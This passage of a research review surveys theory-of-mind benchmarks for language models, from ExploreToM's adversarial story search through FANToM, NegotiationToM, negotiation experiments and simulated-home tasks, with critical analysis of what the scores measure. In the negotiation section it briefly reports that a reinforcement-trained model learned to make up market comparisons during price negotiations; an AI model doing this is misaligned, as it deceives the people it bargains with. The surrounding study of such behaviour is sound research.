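Sclar, Yu and colleagues thought all of these tests used too few plots. Their program, ExploreToM (*Explore Theory-of-Mind*, 2024), allows more kinds of events. Characters can enter and leave rooms, move an object to another container or room, or change its state. They can tell one person or the whole room about a change, or chat about a topic, so that only those who took part know about it. Without anyone else realising, a character may also witness an event, as Nadia did, or be too distracted to notice it. In earlier generators, everyone who saw an event knew exactly who else had seen it.

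The researchers had to program how each event affects beliefs, but many events have the same effect. Peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate both change it visibly, so they can share a rule. Poisoning the apple is more like moving it from a drawer to the fridge, because anyone who didn't see it happen has no reason to suspect a change. Before the story starts, a language model suggests these details, along with names, rooms and containers that fit together, but it isn't used to work out the answers.

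ExploreToM then searches for stories that a particular model, the target, gets wrong. It builds stories three events at a time, asks the target questions about each partial story, and continues with the one that has the lowest value of *f* = *g* + *h*. Here *g* is the share of questions that the target answers correctly. The other term, *h*, is a small penalty for stories that are unlikely to meet the researchers' requirements, such as a certain number of characters. To calculate it, the program generates 50 random continuations:

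*h* = 0.1 × (1 − the share of continuations that meet the requirements)

For example, suppose the target gets 40% of the questions right on one partial story, and 20 of the 50 continuations (a share of 0.4) fail to meet the requirements. The total is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44. A second partial story on which the target gets 50% right has a total of at least 0.50, so the program extends the first. Sclar and colleagues call this A\* search, after a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route. They allowed the program to evaluate 50 partial stories for each story it produced.

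The program produces a bare list of events, which a language model can rewrite as prose. The model rewrites one event at a time to keep them in order, and a model then checks that the new text still fits the record. A human reader checked the program's answers and found that 99% were right for questions about the bare lists, but 89% for questions about the prose. Sclar and colleagues therefore used the bare lists for testing and kept the prose for training.

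A December 2024 study ran searches with 18 combinations of event types against each of three models. On first-order questions, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 9% to 77% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 0% to 75%. GPT-4o's accuracy was lowest on stories in which characters moved objects between containers and between rooms. Both models did best on stories with chatting, where many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer.

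In one story, Sarah puts a prototype in a filing cabinet, David leaves, and Mark comes in and moves the prototype to a chest. Sarah has been in the room the whole time, but GPT-4o answered that she would look in the cabinet. Pang and colleagues later predicted this kind of mistake, in which a model attributes a false belief to someone who doesn't have one.

Models may often be too quick to assume that people are mistaken. GPT-4o scored 37% on questions that every character would have answered the same way, compared with 58% on questions where their answers would have differed. Sclar and colleagues conclude that models have trouble keeping track of the facts. However, their example of a question with one shared answer still asks where somebody *thinks* a person is, so a model with this tendency would also fail it.

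### What a score on searched stories measures

An ordinary score estimates how often a model succeeds on a certain kind of story. A score on searched stories also depends on how long the program searched. Suppose a model gets every question right with a probability of 70%, so that no story is harder than any other, and each story has five questions. The chance that it gets at most one right on a given story is

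0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 3.1%

The chance that 50 stories include at least one such story is 1 − 0.969⁵⁰, or about 79%. A program that keeps the hardest of 50 will therefore usually find a story on which this model scores 20% or less, even though the model's real success rate is 70%. This is only a rough picture of ExploreToM's search, because its partial stories build on one another. But in a test with Llama-3.1-70B, generating many stories and keeping the hardest worked almost as well as the search, with accuracy only two points higher.

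Sclar and colleagues also tested each model on stories that the program had chosen to defeat the other two. These are the percentages of correct answers to first- and second-order questions:

| Stories chosen to defeat | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 57 | 68 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 61 | 32 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68 | 74 | 30 |

GPT-4o's score varies by 13 points depending on the target, so some of the difficulty is specific to the model the program targeted. The rest may come from weaknesses that the models share, but we would also need scores on stories generated without the search to judge how much. The table gives a better idea of GPT-4o's overall performance than the 9%, which was its lowest score in 18 settings. Llama's 0% and GPT-4o's 9% can't show which model is better, because they come from different tests.

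The program had searched for difficult lists of events, not difficult prose, and accuracy rose by 12 points on average when the lists were rewritten as prose. The largest rise was from 12% to 73%. Sclar and colleagues point out that the rewriting sometimes made a character's beliefs more explicit. Scores would also rise if some failures on the original lists had been bad luck. Prose isn't always easier, though. Lu and colleagues later gave GPT-4o both versions of an ExploreToM test, and it scored 62% on the prose and 67% on the lists.

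Stories found by search are still useful for finding out how a model fails, and researchers can repeat the search for each new model. Researchers have since adapted ExploreToM so that the model acts in the story instead of answering questions about it.

### Training on generated stories

Since the program supplies the answers, its stories can also be used to train models. Sclar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 ExploreToM questions. The model's score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM and from 75% to 81% on BigToM. It stayed below 1% on FANTOM, perhaps because the conversations in that benchmark are much longer than the training stories.

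To get a large improvement on ToMi, the researchers had to include many stories in which characters' beliefs differ. When they generated stories at random from ToMi's three types of event, only 13–32% contained any question whose answer depended on which character it was about.

The large gains on ToMi and Hi-ToM are less impressive than they look, because ExploreToM includes nearly all the events that those tests use. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 3,200 questions from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, none beyond third order, giving it the right answers but no reasoning. Its accuracy on fourth-order questions rose from 24% to 88%, compared with 46% for GPT-4o without this training. When they trained a slightly larger model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, its accuracy on Hi-ToM nearly doubled while its written reasoning shrank by 88%. Lu and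 colleagues suspect that models can solve these tests without reasoning about anyone's mental states.

Sarangi and Salam found similar signs in Qwen2.5-7B. They used reinforcement learning to train it on seven combinations of Hi-ToM, FANTOM and ExploreToM, and it improved a lot on the tests it had trained on. On OpenToM, which they had left out of training, the trained versions scored between 57% and 62%, while the untrained model scored 59% with a chain of thought. After training on the first three orders of Hi-ToM, the model got 73% of first-order questions right and 94% of fourth-order ones, even though fourth-order questions have more nesting.

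The design of Hi-ToM suggests a possible reason. In the simplest stories, all five characters start in one room and leave one at a time, and each may move the object before leaving. A fourth-order question names four of the five characters. If the first to leave is among them, the answer is wherever the object was when she left, because she knows nothing about later moves and the others know that she doesn't. She is among the four 80% of the time, so a model that always gives that location will get at least 80% of these questions right. A first-order question is about her only 20% of the time, so the same rule works less well. False messages and longer stories complicate this, but a model that has learned such a rule could easily do better on more deeply nested questions.

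### Tracking the world and tracking minds

Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, built StorySim to control precisely when events happen in a story. The program starts from a storyboard that lists the characters, the locations and how they connect, the length of the story, and a few events that must happen at set times. It fills in everything else at random without contradicting the storyboard. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, both scored 100% on a five-event version of the Sally–Anne test. On random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87%.

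The program can also test whether models fail because they lose track of events or because they lose track of beliefs. Suppose Bob and Charlie are in a room with Alice and see her go to another room. Charlie later runs into her somewhere else, and then she moves again when nobody is watching. These two questions have the same answer:

- Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?
- When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go?

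In the spring of 2026, Getachew and Saparov asked models factual questions and questions about beliefs, using stories with 100 events. Every model they tested, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 family, did much worse on the belief questions. GPT-5.4 and the much older GPT-4 scored only 9 points apart on those. Replacing the people in the factual questions with objects made little difference to the GPT and Qwen models' scores.

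This is weaker evidence that beliefs are the hard part than it looks, because only the factual question specifies which event to look for. To answer the belief question, the model has to work that out first. A question about an out-of-date photograph, like the ones Sahin and colleagues used, would require the same extra step without involving anyone's mind.

Sclar and colleagues found that models did worst when all the characters agreed. Both that result and StorySim's are what we would expect from models that follow the facts fairly well but often misjudge who knows them. The two results also seem to conflict, but StorySim's factual questions don't mention beliefs, and its program doesn't select stories that a model fails.

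Getachew and Saparov also looked at how models go wrong. They varied the number of events between the last time Bob saw Alice move and when she moved again without his knowledge. If models favoured recent information, they should often give her latest location, but the researchers found no significant evidence of this. The most common wrong location was the place where the characters had first met. In many other failures, models gave no location. GPT-4 often replied that it didn't have enough information, as it had on the faux pas test, and R1 often ran out of space while writing its chain of thought. Twelve students who tried StorySim's first-order questions averaged 96%.

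### Beliefs that change over time

In most of these tests, the questions are about what someone believes at the end of a story. In conversation, we often need to know how a person's view has changed and why. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynToM, which tests whether models can follow such changes. Each story has five linked scenes. GPT-4-Turbo writes a plan of the main character's beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in every scene, with a reason for each change, and then writes dialogue to match. The correct answers come from this plan. Unlike ToMi and ExploreToM, DynToM does not use fixed rules to derive the character's beliefs from events, so four people rated the material and the researchers discarded weak plans and scenes.

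Ten graduate students answered 77.7% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4o scored 64.0% and the ten models averaged 33.0%. GPT-4o scored between 81% and 95% on questions about a single scene, depending on the type of mental state, and beat the students on emotions, intentions and actions. On questions about a change between scenes, it scored between 44% and 56%, while the students stayed above 73%.

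A model closely related to GPT-4o wrote the plans and the dialogue, which may partly explain GPT-4o's lead on single scenes. Some low scores are also suspect. DeepSeek-V2 scored 7.2%, worse than guessing among the seven or eight options, so it may have had trouble with the answer format.

Some of the difficulty comes from the length of the stories. When the stories had seven scenes, GPT-4o correctly answered only 26% of the questions about the change from the third scene to the fourth. This rose to 47% when the researchers removed the last three scenes and left the first four unchanged.

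Small models have continued to score low. In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues reported scores between 13% and 36% for three open models. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 20% to 33% when the prompt included other questions about the same story with their answers.

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) treats changing beliefs as a problem of memory. Its test, DToM-Track, consists of conversations between two copies of a language model playing different roles. In one, Alex wants to book a restaurant table for the same day and then learns that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. The program plans such changes in advance. It has each speaker write down their thoughts before speaking, where the other can't see them. It also records when each belief appeared, whether a new one has replaced it and what the speaker believed before.

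Nguyen and colleagues tested six models, all fairly small or old. On average, the models correctly identified the character's current belief 63.9% of the time but the earlier belief only 27.7% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best model, Llama 3.3-70B, scored 71.3% on current beliefs and 40.9% on earlier ones. Llama 3.1-8B scored only 12.1% on earlier beliefs, well below chance, so it must have systematically favored a wrong option, quite possibly the current belief.

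The researchers compare this to two effects in human memory: people give too much weight to recent information, and new beliefs interfere with the recall of old ones. But a language model still has the conversation in its prompt, so it hasn't forgotten the earlier belief in the ordinary sense. The new belief may be easier to find there because the program has speakers announce it with phrases like "I just realized". Getachew and Saparov found no significant preference for recent information in StorySim, where nobody announces that a belief has changed. Nguyen and colleagues plan to vary the announcement phrases and to give the test to people, which would show whether people have the same trouble with earlier beliefs.

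## Inferring wants and beliefs in conversations and negotiations

Tests based on dialogue give models fewer explicit clues than stories do. A narrator can tell the reader who left the room and what each character wants, but a listener in a conversation has to infer this from what people say. People mention their wishes in passing or hide them, they come and go, and they change their minds. This also makes it harder for researchers to establish the right answers, and each of the tests below establishes them in a different way.

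### Missing part of a conversation

Kim and colleagues built FANToM from 256 conversations that an early OpenAI model wrote for them in 2023. The conversations are small talk about topics such as pets and personal growth. Partway through, someone leaves, the others keep talking, and the person comes back. In one conversation, Kailey is away getting coffee when the others learn that Linda's dog is a golden retriever.

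Each set of questions is about one piece of information that somebody missed. The researchers start from a factual question (what breed is Linda's dog?) and turn it into six types of question about what people know or believe:

- What breed would Kailey think the dog is? The model answers in its own words.
- The same question, with a choice between "golden retriever" and an answer that she doesn't know.
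- Who knows the correct answer to the factual question? The model lists the characters.
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? The model again lists the characters, but this time the prompt includes the answer, so it doesn't have to find it first.
- Does David know the correct answer? The model answers yes or no for each character.
- Does David know that Linda has a golden retriever? This is also a yes-or-no question for each character.

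All of these depend on who was there when the breed came up. A model that picks "she doesn't know" for Kailey and then lists her among those who know has contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues call such partial success "illusory" theory of mind, and they count a set as correct only if every answer in it is right. (When they compare models with people, they leave out the free-response question.)

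By this rule, graduate students passed 87.5% of the sets. Among models without special training, GPT-4 (June 2023) did best, passing 26.6% with a chain of thought. ChatGPT passed 3.7% and Llama 2 70B passed 0.4%. Flan-T5 XL, a much smaller model, passed 53.7% after the researchers trained it on other FANToM conversations.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, which had far more chances to fail. They needed about twelve right answers per set, while the students needed about four because they didn't answer the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant after the lists. GPT-4 was still inconsistent. On the questions that gave it the information and only asked who knew it, it was fully correct in 57.7% of sets, compared with 90.6% for the students.

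When models listed the people who knew something, they more often included someone who had missed it than left out someone who had heard it. With a chain of thought, they made the first mistake less often, but most of them made the second more often. On ExploreToM's stories, GPT-4o sometimes made the opposite mistake. Models also did worse when the prompt contained the whole conversation instead of just the part around the person's absence.

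De Haan and colleagues found that newer reasoning models outperformed most other models on several benchmarks, with the widest gap on FANToM. They suspect, plausibly, that the gap is wider there because the all-questions rule penalises inconsistent models most. Distilled models, small models trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, did much worse on FANToM than the other reasoning models, and de Haan and colleagues could not explain why.

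### Recording private thoughts

People also misread each other when nobody has left the room, because they keep most of their thoughts to themselves. *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) recreated this by having Llama-3-70B play both characters in a conversation, each with its own goal and personality. As in DToM-Track, the characters wrote private thoughts before speaking, here by completing a phrase such as "I feel" or "I think that she feels".

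Each thought then became the correct answer to a question about the line that followed it. The three wrong options were thoughts the same character had at other points in the conversation. This stops models from spotting the right answer by its style, but it also changes what the questions measure, because a model may understand what a character wanted and still choose a thought from the wrong point in the conversation.

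ToMATO has about 5,400 questions on beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. In 806 of them, one character has misread the other, for example by mistaking frustration for relief. Hiding the characters' thoughts, goals and personalities from each other produced more misunderstandings. Human judges found them in 51% of the cases they checked, compared with 30.5% when the characters could see everything.

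People scored 87.3% overall, Llama-3.1-70B scored 77.9% and GPT-4o mini scored 73.5%, while guessing would give 25%. These are GPT-4o mini's scores next to people's, in percent:

| | People, own state | GPT-4o mini, own state | People, misread state | GPT-4o mini, misread state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 88 | 76 | 84 | 60 |
| Intention | 97 | 80 | 78 | 47 |
| Desire | 94 | 82 | 78 | 72 |
| Emotion | 94 | 77 | 72 | 72 |
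| Knowledge | 97 | 73 | 94 | 59 |

"Own state" means what a character thinks, wants or feels, and "misread state" means what the other character wrongly takes it to be. The human scores come from only 32 questions per cell, so each question is worth about three points. But that small sample can't explain how poorly GPT-4o mini does on questions about mistaken ideas of intentions and knowledge.

Both models had some advantage, because Llama-3.1-70B is closely related to the model that generated the conversations and GPT-4o mini was used to help decide which questions were valid. Shinoda and colleagues admit that Llama's relation to the generating model makes the comparison unfair. Models did worse on characters who were disagreeable, introverted, neurotic or careless. For example, Llama-3.1-70B scored 85% on agreeable characters and 80% on disagreeable ones. Both models date from 2024, so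 newer ones may well have closed some of the gap.

### Food, water and firewood

Language models wrote the dialogue in both of these tests. *NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) instead used conversations between real people, taken from an existing collection called CaSiNo. In each conversation, two campsite neighbours have to divide three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each neighbour has a private ranking of the three items and argues for what they want with reasons such as having a large group to feed or a dog to keep warm.

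After each round, the model answers three kinds of question about each person:

- **Desire:** which items are this person's high, medium and low priorities, judging by the conversation so far?
- **Belief:** what does this person think the other's priorities are?
- **Intention:** what was this person trying to do with a particular line? There are nine options, including building rapport, finding out the other's preferences and appealing to fairness, and more than one may apply.

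"Not given" is the right answer for any priority that hasn't become clear yet. The benchmark has 395 dialogues and about 13,800 questions. Chan and colleagues took the intentions from strategy labels that came with CaSiNo and had five graduate students label the desires and beliefs.

To check how far the students agreed, they used Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

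Here *P* is the rate at which pairs of annotators agree and *P*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 72% for medium-priority desires to 85% for beliefs about the other person's top priority. If annotators would agree 30% of the time by chance, a kappa of 72% means they agreed about 80% of the time. That is good for this kind of work, but sensible people still disagree on a fair number of the questions.

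One of the dialogues, between neighbours here called Ana and Ben, shows why. In the third round, Ana says that the forest is nearby, so her group would rather have food than firewood. Ben answers that he really needs food too and doesn't care much for water. He asks for three firewood, two food and one water. According to the labels, Ana should now believe that he ranks food first, firewood second and water last.

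Ana refuses and offers Ben two food packages, but wants two of the water and all the firewood. Ben then asks for three packages of firewood, one of food and one of water. He has given up a food package and kept all the firewood, and the label for Ana's belief changes to firewood, food, water.

A little arithmetic supports the change. In a common scoring of this game, each package is worth 5 points to someone who gives it high priority, 4 at medium and 3 at low. Ben could have given up a firewood package instead:

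| Ben keeps | Worth to him if food comes first | Worth to him if firewood comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 firewood, 1 food, 1 water | 20 | 22 |
| 2 firewood, 2 food, 1 water | 21 | 21 |

So his offer is the better choice only if firewood is his first priority. Even then it is better by only one point, and he may be holding on to firewood because Ana has said she can do without it. Ana also demanded all the firewood, but the annotators still ranked her priorities as food, water, firewood. They apparently treated her demand as a bargaining position and his as a sign of what he wanted. They may be right, but a model that read either offer the other way would not clearly have misunderstood the speaker.

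A bigger problem is that, throughout this dialogue, the label for what Ana thinks Ben wants is identical to the label for what Ben wants, and the same is true of Ben's beliefs about Ana. Both labels come from words that both people heard, so there is no information asymmetry between them. A model could answer every belief question here by reporting the other person's desires, which the non-merging criterion is supposed to rule out.

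These are the main scores, in percent. The models answered using a chain of thought. An answer about desires or beliefs counts as correct only if all three priorities are right. The intention score is F1, which falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones.

| | Desires | Beliefs | Intentions | All three right | Beliefs right for the whole dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 91 | 84 | 44 | 75 |
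| GPT-4 | 63 | 58 | 35 | 3 | 14 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50 | 41 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 30 | 24 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 28 | 21 | 37 | 1 | 0 |

The human score is based on the majority vote of three graduate students, which is probably more accurate than one student's answers would be. Even so, they got all three kinds of question right together less than half the time. They did much better on desires and beliefs, so the intention labels probably caused the low score. "Let's work together on a deal" could reasonably count as building rapport, promoting cooperation or both.

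The models often named an item when the right answer was "not given". Some of their other mistakes had little to do with inferring mental states. When Chan and colleagues asked about the three priorities in separate prompts, GPT-4's score on desires (without a chain of thought) fell from 63% to 40%. It would correctly identify water as the highest priority and food as the lowest, then answer that the medium priority was not given, although only firewood was left.

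All of these models date from 2023. Researchers have since had newer models play the same campsite game, which tests something different.

### Does knowing what someone wants make a better negotiator?

If Ana knows that Ben cares most about firewood, she can let him have it and ask for food in return. Four studies from 2026 suggest that a model's ability to infer preferences is much less closely linked to how good its deals are than this example implies.

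In live negotiations, models often fail to identify what the other side wants. In *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models from two families conducted 160 five-issue negotiations over job offers and supply contracts. When asked afterwards for the other side's top priority, the models were right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A model that had only read the transcript did about as well (53.8%), so taking part gave no advantage.

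Li and colleagues then gave these uninvolved readers different private interests while keeping the transcript the same. Readers whose priorities matched those of the negotiator they were judging identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time, compared with 51.6% for readers with opposing interests. Since only the reader's interests had changed, the models must have been projecting them onto the negotiator. Most of the difference came from matching interests, which raised the score well above 53.8%, while opposing interests barely lowered it.

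The models reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but the deals were poor. Every negotiation included one issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome, and 76.6% of the deals failed to include that outcome. Random deals that both sides would accept do about as well on that issue. The models did somewhat better on total value, losing 20.5% of the available value, compared with 24.1% for random deals.

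Better information alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and colour. Depending on the condition, the buyer, the seller, both or neither received a ranked summary of the other's preferences. The models' written reasoning showed that they took in this information early and accurately.

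When only the seller had the summary, the seller ended up worse off than with no information, and the buyer better off. Informed sellers moved towards what the buyer wanted without getting enough in return. The final terms also depended far more on the first price proposed than on what the two sides valued. Cosentino and colleagues tried making each agent write down, before every offer, what it would give and what it would ask for, but this did not make the agreements more efficient. They repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1.

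Perhaps a model trained as an assistant treats a list of someone's preferences as a list of requests. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that training for helpfulness and agreeableness produces weak negotiators. In one of their games, Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion parameters, was buying an item listed at $275 and had a private target of $209. It opened at $209 and eventually paid $275. In games of this type, more than half of its messages revealed its target price.

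Their method, SocialRL, uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for the deals it gets. In the campsite game, the untrained model once asked for all three food packages, then dropped to one after a single refusal. After training, it tended to insist on a minimum amount of what it needed most. Its average score in that game rose from 0.476 to 0.503 on a scale from 0 to 1, about level with GPT-5.1 (0.499) and GPT-5.2 (0.488) but below GPT-5.5 (0.559). The gains in other games were much larger. But the model also learned to make up market comparisons in some price negotiations.

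In a separate experiment, published with the rest in August 2026, Hua and colleagues tested theory of mind directly. The untrained model correctly inferred the other side's preferences 61.8% of the time and predicted the other side's next move about 54% of the time. They then had the model write down, at each turn, what the other side wanted, what the model itself would do, and how the other side would respond.

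Asking for these steps in the prompt lowered the model's average payoff over four games from 0.454 to 0.353. Training it on examples from GPT-5.2 that included the steps raised the payoff to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on examples without them, so the written steps seem to help once the model has learned to use them.

Training improved the prediction of next moves by about 30 percentage points, but accuracy at inferring preferences reached only 63% to 71%. Trained versions of the model that predicted the next move better also negotiated better, whereas accuracy on preferences had little relation to the outcome. Hua and colleagues conclude that a negotiator has to anticipate how the other side will react to a particular offer, as well as know what they want.

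That fits Cosentino and colleagues' results, but the correlation only weakly supports it. Preference inference varied so little between versions that it could hardly have correlated strongly with anything. Imitating a better negotiator could also improve both a model's predictions and its deals without one causing the other. And the difference between 61.8% and 54% doesn't show that the model was worse at predicting moves, because guessing may be easier in one task than in the other.

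Another approach is to take the estimation of preferences out of the language model's hands. Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, did this in a simulated dispute over a sports facility, with GPT-4.1 playing all six parties. Of 720 possible deals, only three were acceptable to everyone. Their program keeps a list of hypotheses about each party's priorities and updates the probability of each one after every offer:

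*P*(*h* | *d*, *z*) ∝ *P*(*d* | *h*) × *P*(*z* | *h*) × *P*(*h*)

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *d* is the party's latest offer, and *z* is a preference that GPT-4.1 has extracted from what the party said. The probability of a party saying that an issue matters is that issue's share of the total weight under the hypothesis. For offers, the program assumes that parties gradually lower their demands. If *U* is what the offer would be worth to the party under the hypothesis, and *u* is what the party should be holding out for by this stage, then

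*P*(*d* | *h*) ∝ exp(−(*U* − *u*)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how far offers may stray from *u*.

For Ben, the method gives the same answer as the annotators, firewood. Suppose that food first and firewood first are equally likely before he says anything. The chance of his saying he needs food is 5/12 if food comes first and 4/12 if firewood does, so his words favour food by 5 to 4. Suppose also that he should be holding out for about 22 points (*u* = 22), with σ = 2. His last offer is worth 20 points to him if food comes first and 22 if firewood does, so the relative likelihoods are 0.61 and 1. Multiplying these by 5 and 4 gives about 3 to 4, or a 57% chance that firewood comes first. With a lower value for *u*, the answer could easily be food.

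Konishi and colleagues ran 500 negotiations with each method. The error in this table is the mean squared error of the lead party's estimates, and the last column gives the share of negotiations that ended in a deal acceptable to all six when every party used the method:

| Method | Error | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimates | – | 37% |
| Formula, offers only | 189 | 56% |
| Formula, offers and words | 159 | 62% |
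| GPT-4.1 estimates the scores itself | 163 | 32% |

GPT-4.1's own estimates were nearly as accurate as the best method's, but the parties agreed less often with them than with no estimates. The offers-only formula had the largest error but the second-highest agreement rate. Konishi and colleagues suggest that the combined method did best because its errors were more evenly spread across the parties. That can't be the whole explanation, because the offers-only formula had the most uneven errors of the three. Both successful methods update their estimates by a fixed rule, so perhaps consistency from one round to the next matters more than average accuracy.

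The combined method also assumes that people are broadly truthful about what they want, which is risky in a negotiation. Li and colleagues did let some negotiators misrepresent their priorities. Those negotiations lost 21.6% of the available value, compared with 19.5% when the models were told to be honest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

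## Using beliefs to coordinate in simulated homes and games

When Cosentino and colleagues gave car sellers a summary of what the buyer wanted, the sellers understood it but got worse deals. Riemer and colleagues argue that most theory-of-mind benchmarks would miss this problem, because a model only has to say what someone thinks or will do, without using the answer. Other researchers have since built tests in word games and simulated homes where the model has to use what it infers about others.

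### Predicting a move and responding to it

When a language model makes a prediction in response to one prompt and chooses an action in response to another, the prediction may have no influence on the action. If it has none, a high score for literal theory of mind is weak evidence of how the model will act.

To show that the two can come apart, Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock paper scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. They measured each model's regret, which is the reward it missed by not playing as well as possible:

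regret = Σ (*b*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *b*ₜ is the reward for the best move in round *t* and *r*ₜ is the reward the model got. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, paper earns 1 every round and random play averages 0, so random play has an average regret of 1 per round.

The researchers also had each model predict the opponent's moves, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had always played the winning reply to its own prediction:

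| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Falcon 40B | 96% | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The program in the last row just keeps a table of what has happened so far. Falcon predicted the opponent almost as well as the program did, but its own play was hardly better than random.

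No opponent can exploit a rock-paper-scissors player who picks at random, with all three moves equally likely. Riemer and colleagues accept that this makes sense against an ideal opponent, but people are not ideal, and someone who has played rock fifty times in a row will probably play it again.

In follow-up experiments, they told Llama-3 70B the opponent's next move, so it had nothing left to predict. Its regret fell from 0.44 to 0.24, still well above the program's 0.08. When they left out the record of earlier rounds, its regret was 1.28, worse than random play. The moves in this experiment had arbitrary names such as "J" and "F", so the model had to find the winning reply in a list of rules. Its failure to choose good moves here has little to do with understanding another player.

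The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers obtained the predictions. The high scores in the table come from having models continue a written record of the game. After fifty lines that end in the same move, a language model will tend to repeat that move whether or not it recognizes that there is another player. When the researchers instead asked Mixtral a direct question, its accuracy fell from 97% to 60%, and with a chain of thought it fell to 34%, about chance. With a chain of thought, Mixtral played better than it would have by following its own predictions.

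A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a small reasoning model, showed the same reversal. Its regret was 0.07, slightly better than the program's, although it predicted only 64% of the moves correctly. Against an opponent that reacted to its earlier moves, its regret rose to 0.91.

These results support the claim that neither ability implies the other, at least in these older models. GPT-5 has since scored about equally well at answering and at acting in a persuasion task. Whether the usual benchmarks are "broken", as Riemer and colleagues put it, depends on what we want to learn from them. The researchers accept that literal theory of mind may be enough when a model only advises a person who makes the decision.

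They tested no people, although the argument assumes that people act on their predictions. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) considers the possibility that people who do badly at rock paper scissors struggle to plan the right move even when they know the opponent's strategy. *DialToM* (2026) still builds a dialogue benchmark around the distinction between knowing and acting, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the "knowing-doing gap".

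Tests that ask models to act can also go wrong in ways that a questionnaire can't. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects the pair's earlier study of 1,855 games. A limit on answer length had caused some models to return nothing, and the software had filled in a fixed move without flagging it, so anyone reading the scores would have taken these moves for the models' choices. In a game where two players try to say the same word, they made up 36% of the recorded moves.

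### Questions about people in a simulated home

Many tests set in homes still consist only of questions, but they replace some of the text with video. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 600 two-option questions about 134 simulator-generated videos of a person looking for household objects. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table and later seems to be heading for some cabinets or the microwave. The accompanying text mentions a cupcake in the microwave. She is more likely to want the cupcake, because if she wanted the glass, she would have picked it up when she saw it. The model needs both the video and the text to work this out.

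Each question about beliefs includes an assumption about what the person wants. If Jennifer wants a cupcake and is about to open a cabinet, the right answer is that she thinks there is one inside, whether or not there is. The test includes both cases, so a model that answers according to what is actually in the cabinet will get the false-belief version wrong. However, a model could answer both correctly by assuming that people expect to find what they want in whatever they are about to open. For other questions, the model has to consider what the person did earlier. If Charles wants salmon, passes the fridge without checking it and never goes back, he probably thinks there is none in it.

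*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) added a second person, who may be helping or hindering the first. The benchmark has 225 interactions and 900 questions about beliefs, social goals and beliefs about the other person's goals. In one example, John asks Mary where the beer is, she suggests the coffee table, and he finds it there. Mary may have been trying to help him, or she may have been trying to hinder him and thought the beer was somewhere else. Her suggestion fits both explanations, so the question has to specify which goal to assume.

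People were nearly perfect on MuMA-ToM, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were much less reliable. GPT-4 made large, systematic errors on MMToM-QA. Both groups of researchers got better results from a program that considers possible goals and beliefs and uses a language model to estimate how likely the person's actions would be under each. Konishi and colleagues later applied the same approach to negotiation. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones.

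*SoMi-ToM* (2025) extends this kind of testing to social interactions seen from more than one perspective. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticises benchmarks such as MuMA-ToM for their artificial data and lack of live interaction. A model can answer every question about one character in these tests without having to decide what to tell another.

### Sharing a house and a few messages

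*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark of 300 tasks in which language models control agents in a simulated 3D house. Most tasks involve three agents. Every task bars agents from certain rooms and limits the number of messages they can send, and in 57% of the tasks an agent can message only certain others.

All the agents receive the same general instructions, such as preparing the house for an inspection. Each agent may also have private facts, such as which cabinet an object belongs on. These facts never include advice about whom to tell or when, so the agents have to decide that themselves. In half of the tasks, they have private goals in addition to the shared one.

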